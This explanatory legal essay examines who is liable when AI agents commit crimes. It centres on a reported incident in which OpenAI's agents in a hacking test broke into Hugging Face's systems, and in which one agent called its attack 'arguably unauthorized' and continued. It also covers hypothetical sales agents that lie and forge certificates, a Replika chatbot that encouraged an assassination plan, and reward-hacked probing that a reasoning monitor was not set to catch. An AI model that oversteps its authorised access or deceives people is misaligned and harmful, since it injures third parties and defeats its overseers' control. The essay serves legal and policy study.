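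Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the models' behaviour, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that neither organisation assessed how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how thoroughly the company investigated. Internal messages from early July could make the restart look better or much worse.

### Looking for a person who meant to get in

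The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The CFAA offences that best fit an intrusion like this require the defendant to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that requires prosecutors to also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

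Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the break-in, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". In the agents' logs, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then continued to pursue its goal. If an employee had written that, prosecutors would have evidence of intent and knowledge, and they could attribute both to OpenAI under the federal rule on employees' crimes.

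The law does not treat software as having a guilty mind, so prosecutors need a person who had one, and nobody in the public record fits that description. OpenAI's staff did tell the agents to hack, but only into targets that the company had provided for the purpose, and giving that instruction does not amount to intending a break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until a week after the intrusion ended, so nobody could have chosen to let it continue.

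In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins also said that the crime is knowingly hacking a website. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

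Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it did not know they were capable of it. Kajunju argues that no company can say that after a second, third or fourth incident. OpenAI has said that its models also got into Australian government systems, and Johnson refers to hacks by models at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

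Kajunju is right that these companies now know about the danger. But the CFAA requires the access itself to be intentional, and knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular agent will break into a particular company. A trucking company knows that its drivers will have some accidents, but it does not intend any of them. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of recklessness than of intent, though even then it matters when OpenAI learned about each one. If agents entered a government website in June and OpenAI only discovered it in September, that intrusion is not evidence of what the company knew in July.

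### Whether the restart was reckless

On July 7, OpenAI restarted a test of its agents' hacking ability, two days after finding that the agents had taken over one of the company's own servers. Staff knew by then that part of the isolated environment meant to keep the agents away from other people's computers had failed.

OpenAI would answer that it fixed the problem before restarting. Its staff removed the shared credentials that the agents had misused, blocked the vulnerable part of the server and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. People who believe they have fixed a flaw are not consciously ignoring it. The staff's mistake was to treat the episode as a flaw in one server, when the agents that had found it were still running and could look for another. Missing that risk was careless, but OpenAI was reckless only if somebody saw the risk and restarted anyway.

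A prosecutor could try to use the collective-knowledge doctrine from the Bank of New England case to combine what the team knew in May, what the on-call staff knew in June and what the leaders knew in July. The doctrine fits this case better than the Florida shooting, because employees here each knew some of the relevant facts. Their combined knowledge would show that the company knew its agents were coordinating, reaching the internet and taking over servers. If the court accepted the doctrine, a jury might well find the restart reckless.

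Recklessness alone would probably not be enough under the CFAA. One of its offences covers someone who "recklessly causes damage", but only if that person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. It is meant for a hacker who breaks in to look around and crashes the system by accident. California's computer-crime law likewise requires the defendant to have accessed the computer knowingly.

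Because the agents only took data and code, the obvious charge is hacking, which requires intent. If they had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, prosecutors could have considered manslaughter, which does not require anyone to have intended the intrusion.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to show a violation of the same provisions, so a civil claim raises the same problem of intent. The statute does not allow claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would have a better chance with an ordinary negligence claim under state law, because it would not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew about the intrusion.

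Foreseeability should be easy to prove. OpenAI isolated its tests partly to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside world, so it had thought of the risk. It had also known for years that models sometimes cheat when a task is too hard, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

Hugging Face's best evidence that OpenAI was careless is that OpenAI failed to use a precaution it already had. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning and reports signs of misconduct. Before July, this software monitored many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face therefore has a good argument that the precaution would have worked, though OpenAI could reply that the version available in July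 was not as good.

Other safeguards are weaker evidence. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But those safeguards could also hide the abilities the test was meant to measure. Monitoring avoids this problem because it can run without restricting what the agent does.

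OpenAI would point out that the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. It could also blame Hugging Face for weaknesses in its own systems, and the users who had left their credentials on the public internet. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy would not prevent these arguments.

The harder problem for Hugging Face may be that its losses are purely financial, like the hinge supplier's. It presumably had to pay people to investigate, replace credentials and rebuild servers. It could have a strong case on carelessness and still recover little of that money. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and Florida's motion seems to be the main court filing so far that relies on the intrusion.

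### The argument over "rogue" agents

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". In its technical report, it attributes the incident to the models' misaligned behaviour in "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Politicians and journalists have often described such agents as "rogue".

Nguyen and colleagues think this language helps OpenAI. They argue that an agent's outputs come from human processes and decisions, and that there is no evidence that OpenAI was unable to control these agents. They see the incident as a series of conventional safety failures, of a kind companies already answer for. An investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may treat the incident as a novel accident, which is the defence OpenAI would want. Nguyen and colleagues would first ask who restarted the tests and what that person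 knew.

That is mostly persuasive as an account of this incident. The dates show that people received warnings and decided to continue, and a court can judge those decisions without any theory of machine agency. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far in treating the agents' behaviour as simply the result of human choices. Some agents read the same message board and refused to join in, although no employee had decided which agents would refuse. One of them noted that the activity was "clearly unethical".

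Studying the model's behaviour can also help the case against the company. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had probed its systems increasingly often during a run that helped produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded this. This suggests that OpenAI could have discovered the danger months earlier if it had looked.

People who see a responsibility gap are usually talking about the law more generally. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that ordinary civil law is flexible enough to cover many of these attacks, but that an intent requirement written for human offenders limits criminal law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that negligence law will also miss some harm from advanced AI, because a victim must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and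 that would have prevented the injury.

The Hugging Face case supports Ohm's point about criminal law. It is poor evidence for Weil's point, because OpenAI has more or less said which precaution was missing. A better example for Weil would be a developer that monitored every test, stopped at the first warning and still lost control of an agent through a flaw nobody knew about. The victim's losses would be the same, but a negligence claim would probably fail.

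The word "rogue" also matters less than either side suggests. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about "AI models going rogue" and called the company's conduct "reckless" in the same letter. Both descriptions can be true, just as the owner of a dog that slips its lead may be at fault for using a worn-out lead.

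### The open inquiries

In his letter, Hawley announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chairs and asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. The subcommittee cannot impose penalties, but it can publish its findings. Altman declined an invitation to its September 30 hearing. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was working with Congress on federal safety legislation.

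Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and by a coalition of state attorneys general, as well as separate inquiries by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. None appears to have led to a finding or penalty over the intrusion yet.

The FTC can act against an unfair business practice without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The agency has long applied this rule to companies with careless data security, and a federal appeals court accepted that approach in 2015, in a case about the Wyndham hotel chain, whose customers' data hackers had stolen. Here OpenAI's agents did the hacking and the immediate victim was another business, so the FTC would have to explain how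 consumers were injured. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this rule. The usual result is an order to change the practice, with fines if the company disobeys.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the Act would not apply to the most dangerous models while companies were still testing them.

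### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced a bill that would amend the CFAA to close the gap in the hacking law. The bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The agents would still be treated as tools, and only the people and companies behind them could be defendants.

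*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the bill's terms in more detail. Operators, who run an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The US attorney general and the state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

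The rule for operators combines two states of mind. If it requires an operator to know that the agent will hack someone, it adds little to existing law, and OpenAI's staff would not have met it on July 7. If it covers anyone who knowingly runs an agent despite an obvious risk, it would punish decisions like the restart. Hawley's own summary supports the second reading. According to Roll Call, he said before introducing the bill that it would make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design.

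That summary does not match the rule for developers, because "should have known" is a test of negligence, which is rarely enough for a serious crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their companies' products cause damage, which would be a harsh penalty for overlooking a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The same rule would be much easier to defend as a basis for compensation. It would let victims bring claims over badly designed software that the CFAA now excludes.

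The condition about hacking ability would rarely protect a developer, because the leading models can all hack to some degree. OpenAI knew that its research model could hack, since it was measuring how well. Liability would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the parties would argue about the missing monitoring and the restart.

The bill would divide responsibility for the purchasing agent's break-in between two companies. The furniture maker, as the operator, would probably not be liable, because the manager who asked for lower costs had no reason to expect a break-in. The developer would be liable unless it could show that it had taken reasonable steps to stop the agent from attacking other people's computers. If it could, the hinge supplier would have to seek compensation from someone else.

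Bailey doubts that an amendment would solve the problem, partly because laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply equally to every technology. This worry about drafting is reasonable, because a rule for "AI agents" will lead to disputes over which programs count, whereas a rule about recklessly releasing software that attacks other people's computers could also cover a computer worm. Ohm asked Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the CLAIM Act, a House proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

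The Hawley–Murphy bill has sponsors from both parties, but most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The bill does not appear to have advanced since October. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Even if it became law, its criminal penalties could not apply to what OpenAI did in July.

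## The proposal to convict AI systems themselves

The Hawley–Murphy bill would punish the people and companies behind an AI agent and treat the agent as a tool. A few legal scholars would let prosecutors charge the agent itself. The best known is Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he proposed three ways of applying criminal law to AI, the third of which makes the AI the defendant. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini sorts the scholars in this debate into expansionists, moderates and skeptics. No court appears to have convicted an AI system.

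*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes the Random Darknet Shopper, an AI program that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online black market as part of an art project. It bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a gallery displayed. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases but later returned everything except the ecstasy. The prosecutor thought that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to start a public debate.

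### Three ways to prosecute a fraud

Suppose the furniture maker uses a second AI agent to sell office chairs to schools, with a target of 2,000 chairs by the end of term. The schools want chairs that have passed a fire test. These chairs have never been tested, but the agent tells the schools that they passed, and it forges a certificate when one school asks to see it. Fraud typically requires a false statement, knowledge that it is false, and an intention to gain something by it.

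Hallevy's first model is perpetration via another. For example, an adult who sends a small child to deliver drugs is the drug dealer, and the child is an innocent instrument. *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) recounts his examples of a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night, and an owner who orders a household robot to attack intruders. Under this model, the robot has the same legal status as a burglar's screwdriver. So if the manager told the sales agent to lie about the fire test, the manager committed the fraud. Few lawyers would object to this, but the model doesn't cover a manager who asked only for sales.

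The second model, natural and probable consequences, makes a human liable for a crime that they did not plan but should have foreseen. In one of its two versions, the human had no criminal purpose and was merely negligent. A careful manager might have realised that an agent would start lying if it had a demanding target and nobody read its messages. But fraud requires dishonesty, so a manager who was only negligent is not guilty of it. This version works better for deaths, because many legal systems punish grossly negligent killing.

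In the other version, the human used the AI to commit one crime and the AI committed a different one. If the manager had told the agent to steal a rival's customer list and the agent had then defrauded those customers, the manager might be guilty of fraud as well as theft. Abbott and Sarch point out that only this version resembles the doctrine whose name Hallevy borrowed, which normally applies to accomplices. In both versions, the human's liability depends on what they could have foreseen. According to Gless, Silverman and Weigend, an intelligent agent's makers and users can be certain only that it will find its own solutions.

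The third model is direct liability. Hallevy argues that if an AI meets every element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". The sales agent made a false statement. Hallevy defines knowledge as "the sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data" (quoted in Ahern 2015, *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*). The agent had read the product file and found no test result, so it had received the data. His critics dispute whether it understood the data. In *When Robots Kill*, Hallevy contends that none of this requires a major revision of legal theory.

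The models can also apply together, which Hallevy (2019), in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, calls coordination. Convicting the sales agent would therefore not require acquitting the manager.

### Crimes without a human culprit

Abbott and Sarch think that almost every crime involving AI can be traced to a guilty person, so the third model is usually unnecessary. They concentrate on the exceptions, which they call Hard AI Crimes. In these cases, software does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable human is criminally culpable.

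In one of their examples, two expert programmers each contribute code to a self-driving car. The two pieces of code interact in a way that neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car deliberately drives into people wearing striped shirts. In another, a program that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material. Students die, even though both the programmers and Harvard took reasonable care.

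A case can become hard in several ways. Sometimes a guilty person exists but the police cannot find them. Abbott and Sarch mostly set this aside, because anonymous criminals are a problem without AI too. Sometimes so many people worked on the software, or worked on it so long ago, that a court could not practically work out who contributed what. And sometimes a court could identify everyone's mistakes, but each is too small to deserve punishment.

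Abbott and Sarch oppose making every lapse of attention a crime, because police would then have to search a developer's internal affairs for minor carelessness whenever its software hurt somebody. They conclude that any well-designed criminal law will leave some harms without a guilty individual. They find corporate punishment useful in such cases, since a court can condemn a company for defective procedures even if no employee did anything terrible. Courts disagree about how far they can do this, as with the collective-knowledge doctrine. Abbott and Sarch ask why the law couldn't treat software as guilty in its own right if it can treat a company that way.

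In 2019 Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime. The intrusion at Hugging Face comes fairly close, because no human appears to have intended it. But restarting the tests after several warnings was more than a momentary lapse, and it is a better argument for a new offence covering careless companies than for prosecuting the agents.

### Whether software can intend anything

The obvious objection to convicting software is that it has no mind, so it cannot meet the legal requirement of a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider three answers.

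A court could attribute a human's state of mind to the software, much as it attributes an employee's to a company. This fails in the cases Abbott and Sarch care about, because there is no guilty human whose state of mind the court could use. A legislature could instead create strict liability offences for AI, which require no guilty mind. Strict criminal liability is usually unjust because it labels innocent people as wrongdoers, but Abbott and Sarch think this matters much less for software. Even a strict liability offence requires a voluntary act, though, which one standard account defines as a movement guided by conscious mental representations. The legislature would have to change that rule or find a way around it, and a conviction without fault would still express very little condemnation.

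Their third answer is to define intent and knowledge by how they function. They borrow from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people who intend a result guide their conduct towards it, watching for signs of success or failure and adjusting when something gets in the way. If a pedestrian moves, a driver who intends to hit them will steer towards them, while a driver who merely expects to hit them won't.

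The sales agent does well on this test. When the school asked for proof, the agent noticed that its claim was in doubt and forged a certificate to support it. If it had dropped the claim instead, the original statement would look more like an ordinary factual error of the kind language models make. The test therefore separates lying from being wrong, as a fraud trial must.

Similarly, an AI would know a fact if it reliably behaved as though the fact were practically certain, for example by confirming it when asked and changing its plans on learning that it was false. If the sales agent told the manager that the chairs were untested but told the schools that they had passed, that would be good evidence that it knew they were untested. But a language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and then it is unclear which answer shows what it knew. Abbott and Sarch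 accept that the expert evidence could be prohibitively difficult or expensive.

People can also easily see intent where there is none. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam repeat Hallevy's account of a Japanese factory worker whom a robot killed in 1981. In this version, the robot identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into another machine. Factory robots of that time mostly repeated programmed movements and very probably could not recognise a threat. Bratman's test would expose the mistake, because it involves checking whether the arm would have moved differently if the man had stepped aside.

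Other scholars think no amount of purposeful behaviour is enough to justify convicting an AI system. According to Melissaris (2023), Brożek and Jakubiec argue that the law relies on the everyday idea of an agent as someone who can relate to the world through duties and responsibilities, which excludes machines. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, argues that blame presupposes judgement and free will, and that AI systems lack the self-awareness and meaningful purpose these require.

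Defenders of the functional approach can reply that juries also have to infer a human defendant's intent from behaviour, because nobody can see into another person's mind. But jurors can do this partly because they know that the defendant has a mind much like theirs. Defenders can add that courts convict companies, which are not conscious. But under the usual rules, the guilty mind attributed to the company is that of an employee, who is conscious.

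Lagioia and Sartor, in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, separate three requirements that this argument tends to conflate: the prohibited act, the mens rea, and the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility. A six-year-old can lie deliberately to get sweets, and can invent a second lie when the first fails. The child intends to deceive, but no sensible legal system would convict them of fraud. Similarly, a functional test might establish that the sales agent intended to deceive the schools without establishing that it has the capacities needed for responsibility.

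Abbott and Sarch also explain how an AI could be culpable. On a common theory, criminal culpability means showing too little regard for the interests that the law protects. A company does this if it learns that its waste is getting into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI could do so if it was able to take human interests and legal requirements into account, but acted in a way that gave them too little weight. Abbott and Sarch mean only legal culpability, and don't claim that the AI would be morally responsible.

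If a developer trains a sales agent to recognise fraud and the agent commits it anyway, the agent may be culpable. An agent that never learned anything about fraud would be more like a simple tool. A law that punished only the first kind of agent would give developers a reason not to teach their agents about fraud.

### Punishing something that has copies

According to Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, criminalising an act declares it a public wrong and gives people a practical reason to avoid it by threatening punishment. It is doubtful that the threat would influence software. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that punishment deters only those who can recognise that their own choices resemble ones others were punished for. Abbott and Sarch largely accepted this about the AI of 2019, but current agents can read and reason about a conviction. At least one of OpenAI's agents considered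 whether its intrusion was authorised, and then continued. A developer could train agents to care about being punished, but it would be simpler to train them not to commit fraud.

Abbott and Sarch argue instead that convicting an AI would deter people. If a conviction led to the AI's destruction, its owners and developers would lose the money it made, so they would take more care. Their loss would depend on what the court destroyed. If it deleted the running copy that sold the chairs, the furniture maker could start another from the same model within minutes. If it deleted the model, the developer would suffer a serious loss, and so would every other business that used it. A court would first have to decide which of these was "the agent".

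Incapacitation, which means preventing the offender from committing further crimes, makes more sense. A court could order the developer to shut the system down or retrain it. The developer would have to do this to every copy, which may be impossible once people have downloaded the model. Where it is possible, a conviction would be unnecessary, because a regulator could order the same remedy without one, just as regulators recall cars with faulty brakes. A criminal trial would only delay the remedy. Retraining is also the closest equivalent of rehabilitating a human offender, and a regulator could order that too.

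Retribution means giving offenders what they deserve. Schneier, in *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*, asks what it would mean to fine a machine and whether it makes sense to imprison one. Abbott and Sarch assume that AI is not conscious and so cannot find punishment unpleasant, but they point out that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as involving consequences "normally considered unpleasant". The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, but the state still punished him by sending him there. On this reading, deleting an AI might count as punishment even though the AI would not find it unpleasant.

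They also consider whether things can be bad for an AI in the way that drought is bad for a plant. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that living things can do well or badly by the standards of their own way of life. Joel Feinberg had argued decades earlier that only beings with something like beliefs and desires have interests of their own. Even if Foot's view extends to software, it is hard to see why anyone would deserve satisfaction from this kind of harm to an AI. If AI could suffer, retribution would make more sense, but courts would have to avoid punishing it more than it deserved. They would also have to explain why a thousand identical copies that had dealt honestly with customers should be deleted along with the one that lied.

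Finally, a conviction can express condemnation and assure victims that what happened to them was wrong. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that only revenge on a robot may satisfy some of its victims. Abbott and Sarch worry that granting a demand for revenge would come close to mob justice. It might also suggest to the public that AI is an actor on a par with humans. The schools might reasonably wonder why the court condemned a program while the furniture maker kept their money.

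### What people say they want

The argument about condemnation depends partly on whether people want to see AI punished. The computer scientist Gabriel Lima and his co-authors Cha, Jeon and Park tested this in two studies with 3,559 participants in total, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not believe that the agents had mental states or that punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to give the agents the assets or physical independence that fines or imprisonment would require.

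In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human doing the same job, but held the human more responsible in senses that concern present and future duties.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three later studies by the same authors, with 1,153 participants, on what drives this blame. People who thought that what had happened was unfair or harmful blamed designers and users more, but blamed the AI little or no more. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was appropriate at all.

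People do want to punish AI, but that is a weak reason to create a new kind of defendant. Many seem to want the punishment even though they expect it to be useless. The studies also measured reactions to short descriptions of imaginary or simplified cases, so they cannot show whether real victims would feel better after a court convicted a program, especially if the company behind it went free. An essay in the European Review of Books describes the modern rule against punishing those without a guilty mind as a victory of rationality over an older urge to blame, which once led courts to try pigs. On that view, the law should resist the urge to blame robots.

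### Whom the penalty moves

A company can't feel shame or go to prison either, but fines change how companies behave. As Giannini observes, a great many scholars base their arguments for AI liability on the analogy with companies, and fines on companies ultimately affect the people behind them. Shareholders lose money and complain to the directors, who may lose their bonuses. The fine works because the people who feel the loss also control the procedures that led to the crime, and can have a sales manual rewritten, for example.

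If a court fined the sales agent and the furniture maker had to pay, the fine would influence the furniture maker. A legislature could achieve the same thing by making the furniture maker itself liable. If the agent paid from its own account, the fine would still influence whoever had put the money there, but only up to the balance. If the agent had no owner and was funded by its own earnings, the fine would influence nobody, although ownerless software is one of the main reasons for wanting to punish AI directly.

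A conviction could have effects beyond the fine. Schools might refuse to buy from any business that used a model with a criminal record, which would give the developer a strong reason to fix the model. But a judgment against the developer would damage its reputation at least as much, and the developer could defend itself in court.

Punishing the AI can also be unfair to an owner who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch compare this to the harm that fining a company does to innocent shareholders, or that imprisoning a parent does to children. They recommend milder measures such as reprogramming, which would harm the owner less. But a prisoner's children suffer as a side effect of punishing somebody else, whereas software feels nothing, so the owner's loss is the only punishment anyone experiences. That amounts to strict criminal liability for the owner, which Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations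 about imposing on people openly.

### An AI that hires people

In Hallevy's first model, a guilty human uses an innocent machine. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reverses this and imagines an AI agent that plans a crime and hires humans through online labour platforms to carry out the physical parts. Nobody it hires needs to know the whole plan.

Agents can already recruit people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents advertise jobs for humans, such as taking photographs or tasting food. One advertisement from February 2026 was for someone to meet the agent's user at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. It is unclear how the platform works or how it is funded, and some users call it a scam. Krook treats it as a prototype, and the evidence supports little more than that.

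Suppose the sales agent pays three people to help make its forged certificate look convincing. One photographs a genuine certificate at a trade fair, another posts an envelope, and the third answers the phone as "the testing laboratory". The first two have no reason to suspect anything and are probably innocent, but the third is pretending to be a laboratory and may well be guilty. The law normally treats whoever used innocent helpers as the offender. Here that is an AI agent, which cannot be a defendant, acting for a manager who asked for more sales.

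Krook sets out three scenarios. In one, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people to help. That user is guilty under existing law, although investigators may struggle to follow the chain of instructions. In another, the user is anonymous, which Abbott and Sarch would class as an enforcement problem. The law has a gap only in the third, where a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Krook's online post *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money", after which the agent trades on inside information.

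Krook also discusses the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told his AI companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and that the plan was wise. Police later arrested Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook mistakenly says Buckingham Palace), and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement had played a part.

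Krook thinks a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires very little encouragement. An English court has indicated that replying "oh goody" to a man who says he will kill his wife could be enough. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime. The chatbot's messages were encouraging enough, so the case against it would again depend on whether software can have intent.

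Krook rejects criminal liability for AI agents as impractical. He would instead hold users and hired workers responsible through offences of intent or recklessness, and through strict liability where the risk is common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public. Recklessness is a sensible standard for a worker who suspects something and takes the money anyway. Strict liability would be much harsher, because it could convict a worker who posted an envelope without suspecting anything.

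### Charging people for poor supervision

Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI but that the drawbacks are too great. Courts would need a new theory of mens rea for software, and legislatures would have to give AI some kind of legal personhood. This could consist only of duties at first, but Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow. They point out that American companies, which began with a limited set of rights, now have constitutional protection for their political spending. People might also overestimate an AI that the state treats as a responsible adult, which would be dangerous if they relied on it.

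"Punishing Artificial Intelligence" favors extending the law that applies to humans over convicting AI systems. It suggests an AI Abuse Act, which would punish malicious or reckless uses of AI and perhaps also the failure to design, test and monitor it responsibly. The Hawley–Murphy bill takes a similar approach to hacking. For harms that can't be traced to a criminally culpable person, the paper proposes that every AI have a Responsible Person with a legal duty to supervise it, and that breaching the duty negligently or recklessly be a crime.

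Abbott and Sarch considered a register of Responsible Persons, but even simple software can cause unexpected harm, so almost every program would need an entry. They prefer a default rule under which the Responsible Person for a commercial product would be its manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, and finally the user. If a company had to name an individual, it would have to choose an executive, so that it could not scapegoat a junior employee.

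This rule suits a self-driving car better than a sales agent. The sales agent's developer would be the Responsible Person, even though the furniture maker set the target, had the product file and could have read the messages. The parties could agree otherwise in advance, but a law for AI agents should probably give the business that deploys one a duty of its own.

Sachoulidou also discusses a possible offence of endangerment. It could apply to anyone who releases an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards, even if prosecutors cannot prove that the release caused a particular injury. This would avoid the difficulty of tracing harm through many contributors. But it might discourage developers from building systems that improve with use, and a legislature would have to define sufficient safeguards before courts could fairly imprison anyone for lacking them.

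None of these offences would apply to a Responsible Person who supervised an AI with proper care but could not have prevented the harm. Sachoulidou thinks criminal law should accept a gap where nobody can establish a causal link to a human's conduct. Abbott and Sarch would turn to civil law, either making the Responsible Person pay compensation or taxing AI to finance a compensation fund. They compare the fund to the American scheme for people injured by vaccines, which pays victims without requiring them to prove fault.

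## The European Parliament's electronic person and what replaced it

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a compensation fund for harm caused by robots, much like the one Abbott and Sarch later suggested for AI. It also asked the Commission to consider making some robots legal persons. The Parliament made both requests in a non-binding resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, because it cannot propose EU laws itself.

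### Six options for the Commission

Members listed six options. Makers or owners might have to insure certain kinds of robot, as drivers insure their cars. A compensation fund could pay for damage that insurance didn't cover. The Commission would have to decide whether to set up one fund or several. People who contributed to a fund could get limited liability. A registration number would connect each robot with its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the details. The last option was to make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

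The Parliament suggested this only for "the long run". For the time being, members wrote, responsibility had to lie with a human.

Members of the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool under someone's control. Existing rules work if the victim can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it, or can prove that the robot was defective. Members thought both kinds of claim could fail if the robot had learned from its own experience. But they noted that the law could hold makers, owners and users strictly liable, which would solve much of the problem without creating a new legal person.

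The resolution's definition of a smart robot included having at least some physical form, so the furniture maker's purchasing agent, which is only software, would probably not have qualified.

### The open letter

Robot makers objected before the Parliament voted. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, said that electronic persons might arrive in 50 years but not in 10, and that the plan would stunt the development of robotics (Fortune, 2016). Ten years have now passed and, as he predicted, electronic persons have not arrived.

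The best-known response was an open letter to the Commission by Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer. Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts had signed it and called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By June 8 it had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

The letter, reproduced in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, rejects three possible models for an electronic person on legal grounds. A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay. A robot with the status of a company would need people to represent and direct it, and the signatories thought a robot had no such people. A trust would still need a human trustee.

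The point about human rights is weak, because a legislature can grant some legal capacities without the others. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) treats the "fictional" personhood of companies as a separate option from the personhood of human beings. The comparison with companies is a better argument, since somebody has to receive claims and instruct lawyers on an electronic person's behalf. But a legislature could require every robot to have a human representative, so the comparison doesn't rule out electronic persons.

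The signatories also rejected the belief that liability for harm caused by autonomous robots would be impossible to prove, which they blamed on science fiction and an inflated view of what robots could do. They may have underestimated how quickly AI would advance, since agents now break into computers that nobody told them to attack. But they were largely right about liability, because Tesla, Air Canada and Google all lost in court without anyone treating a machine as a person.

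The RENFORCE post's author signed the letter after a seminar in Utrecht, where the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status. The EU can harmonise national laws to help its internal market work, but a new kind of legal person would significantly affect each country's private law.

### A shield for the people behind the machine

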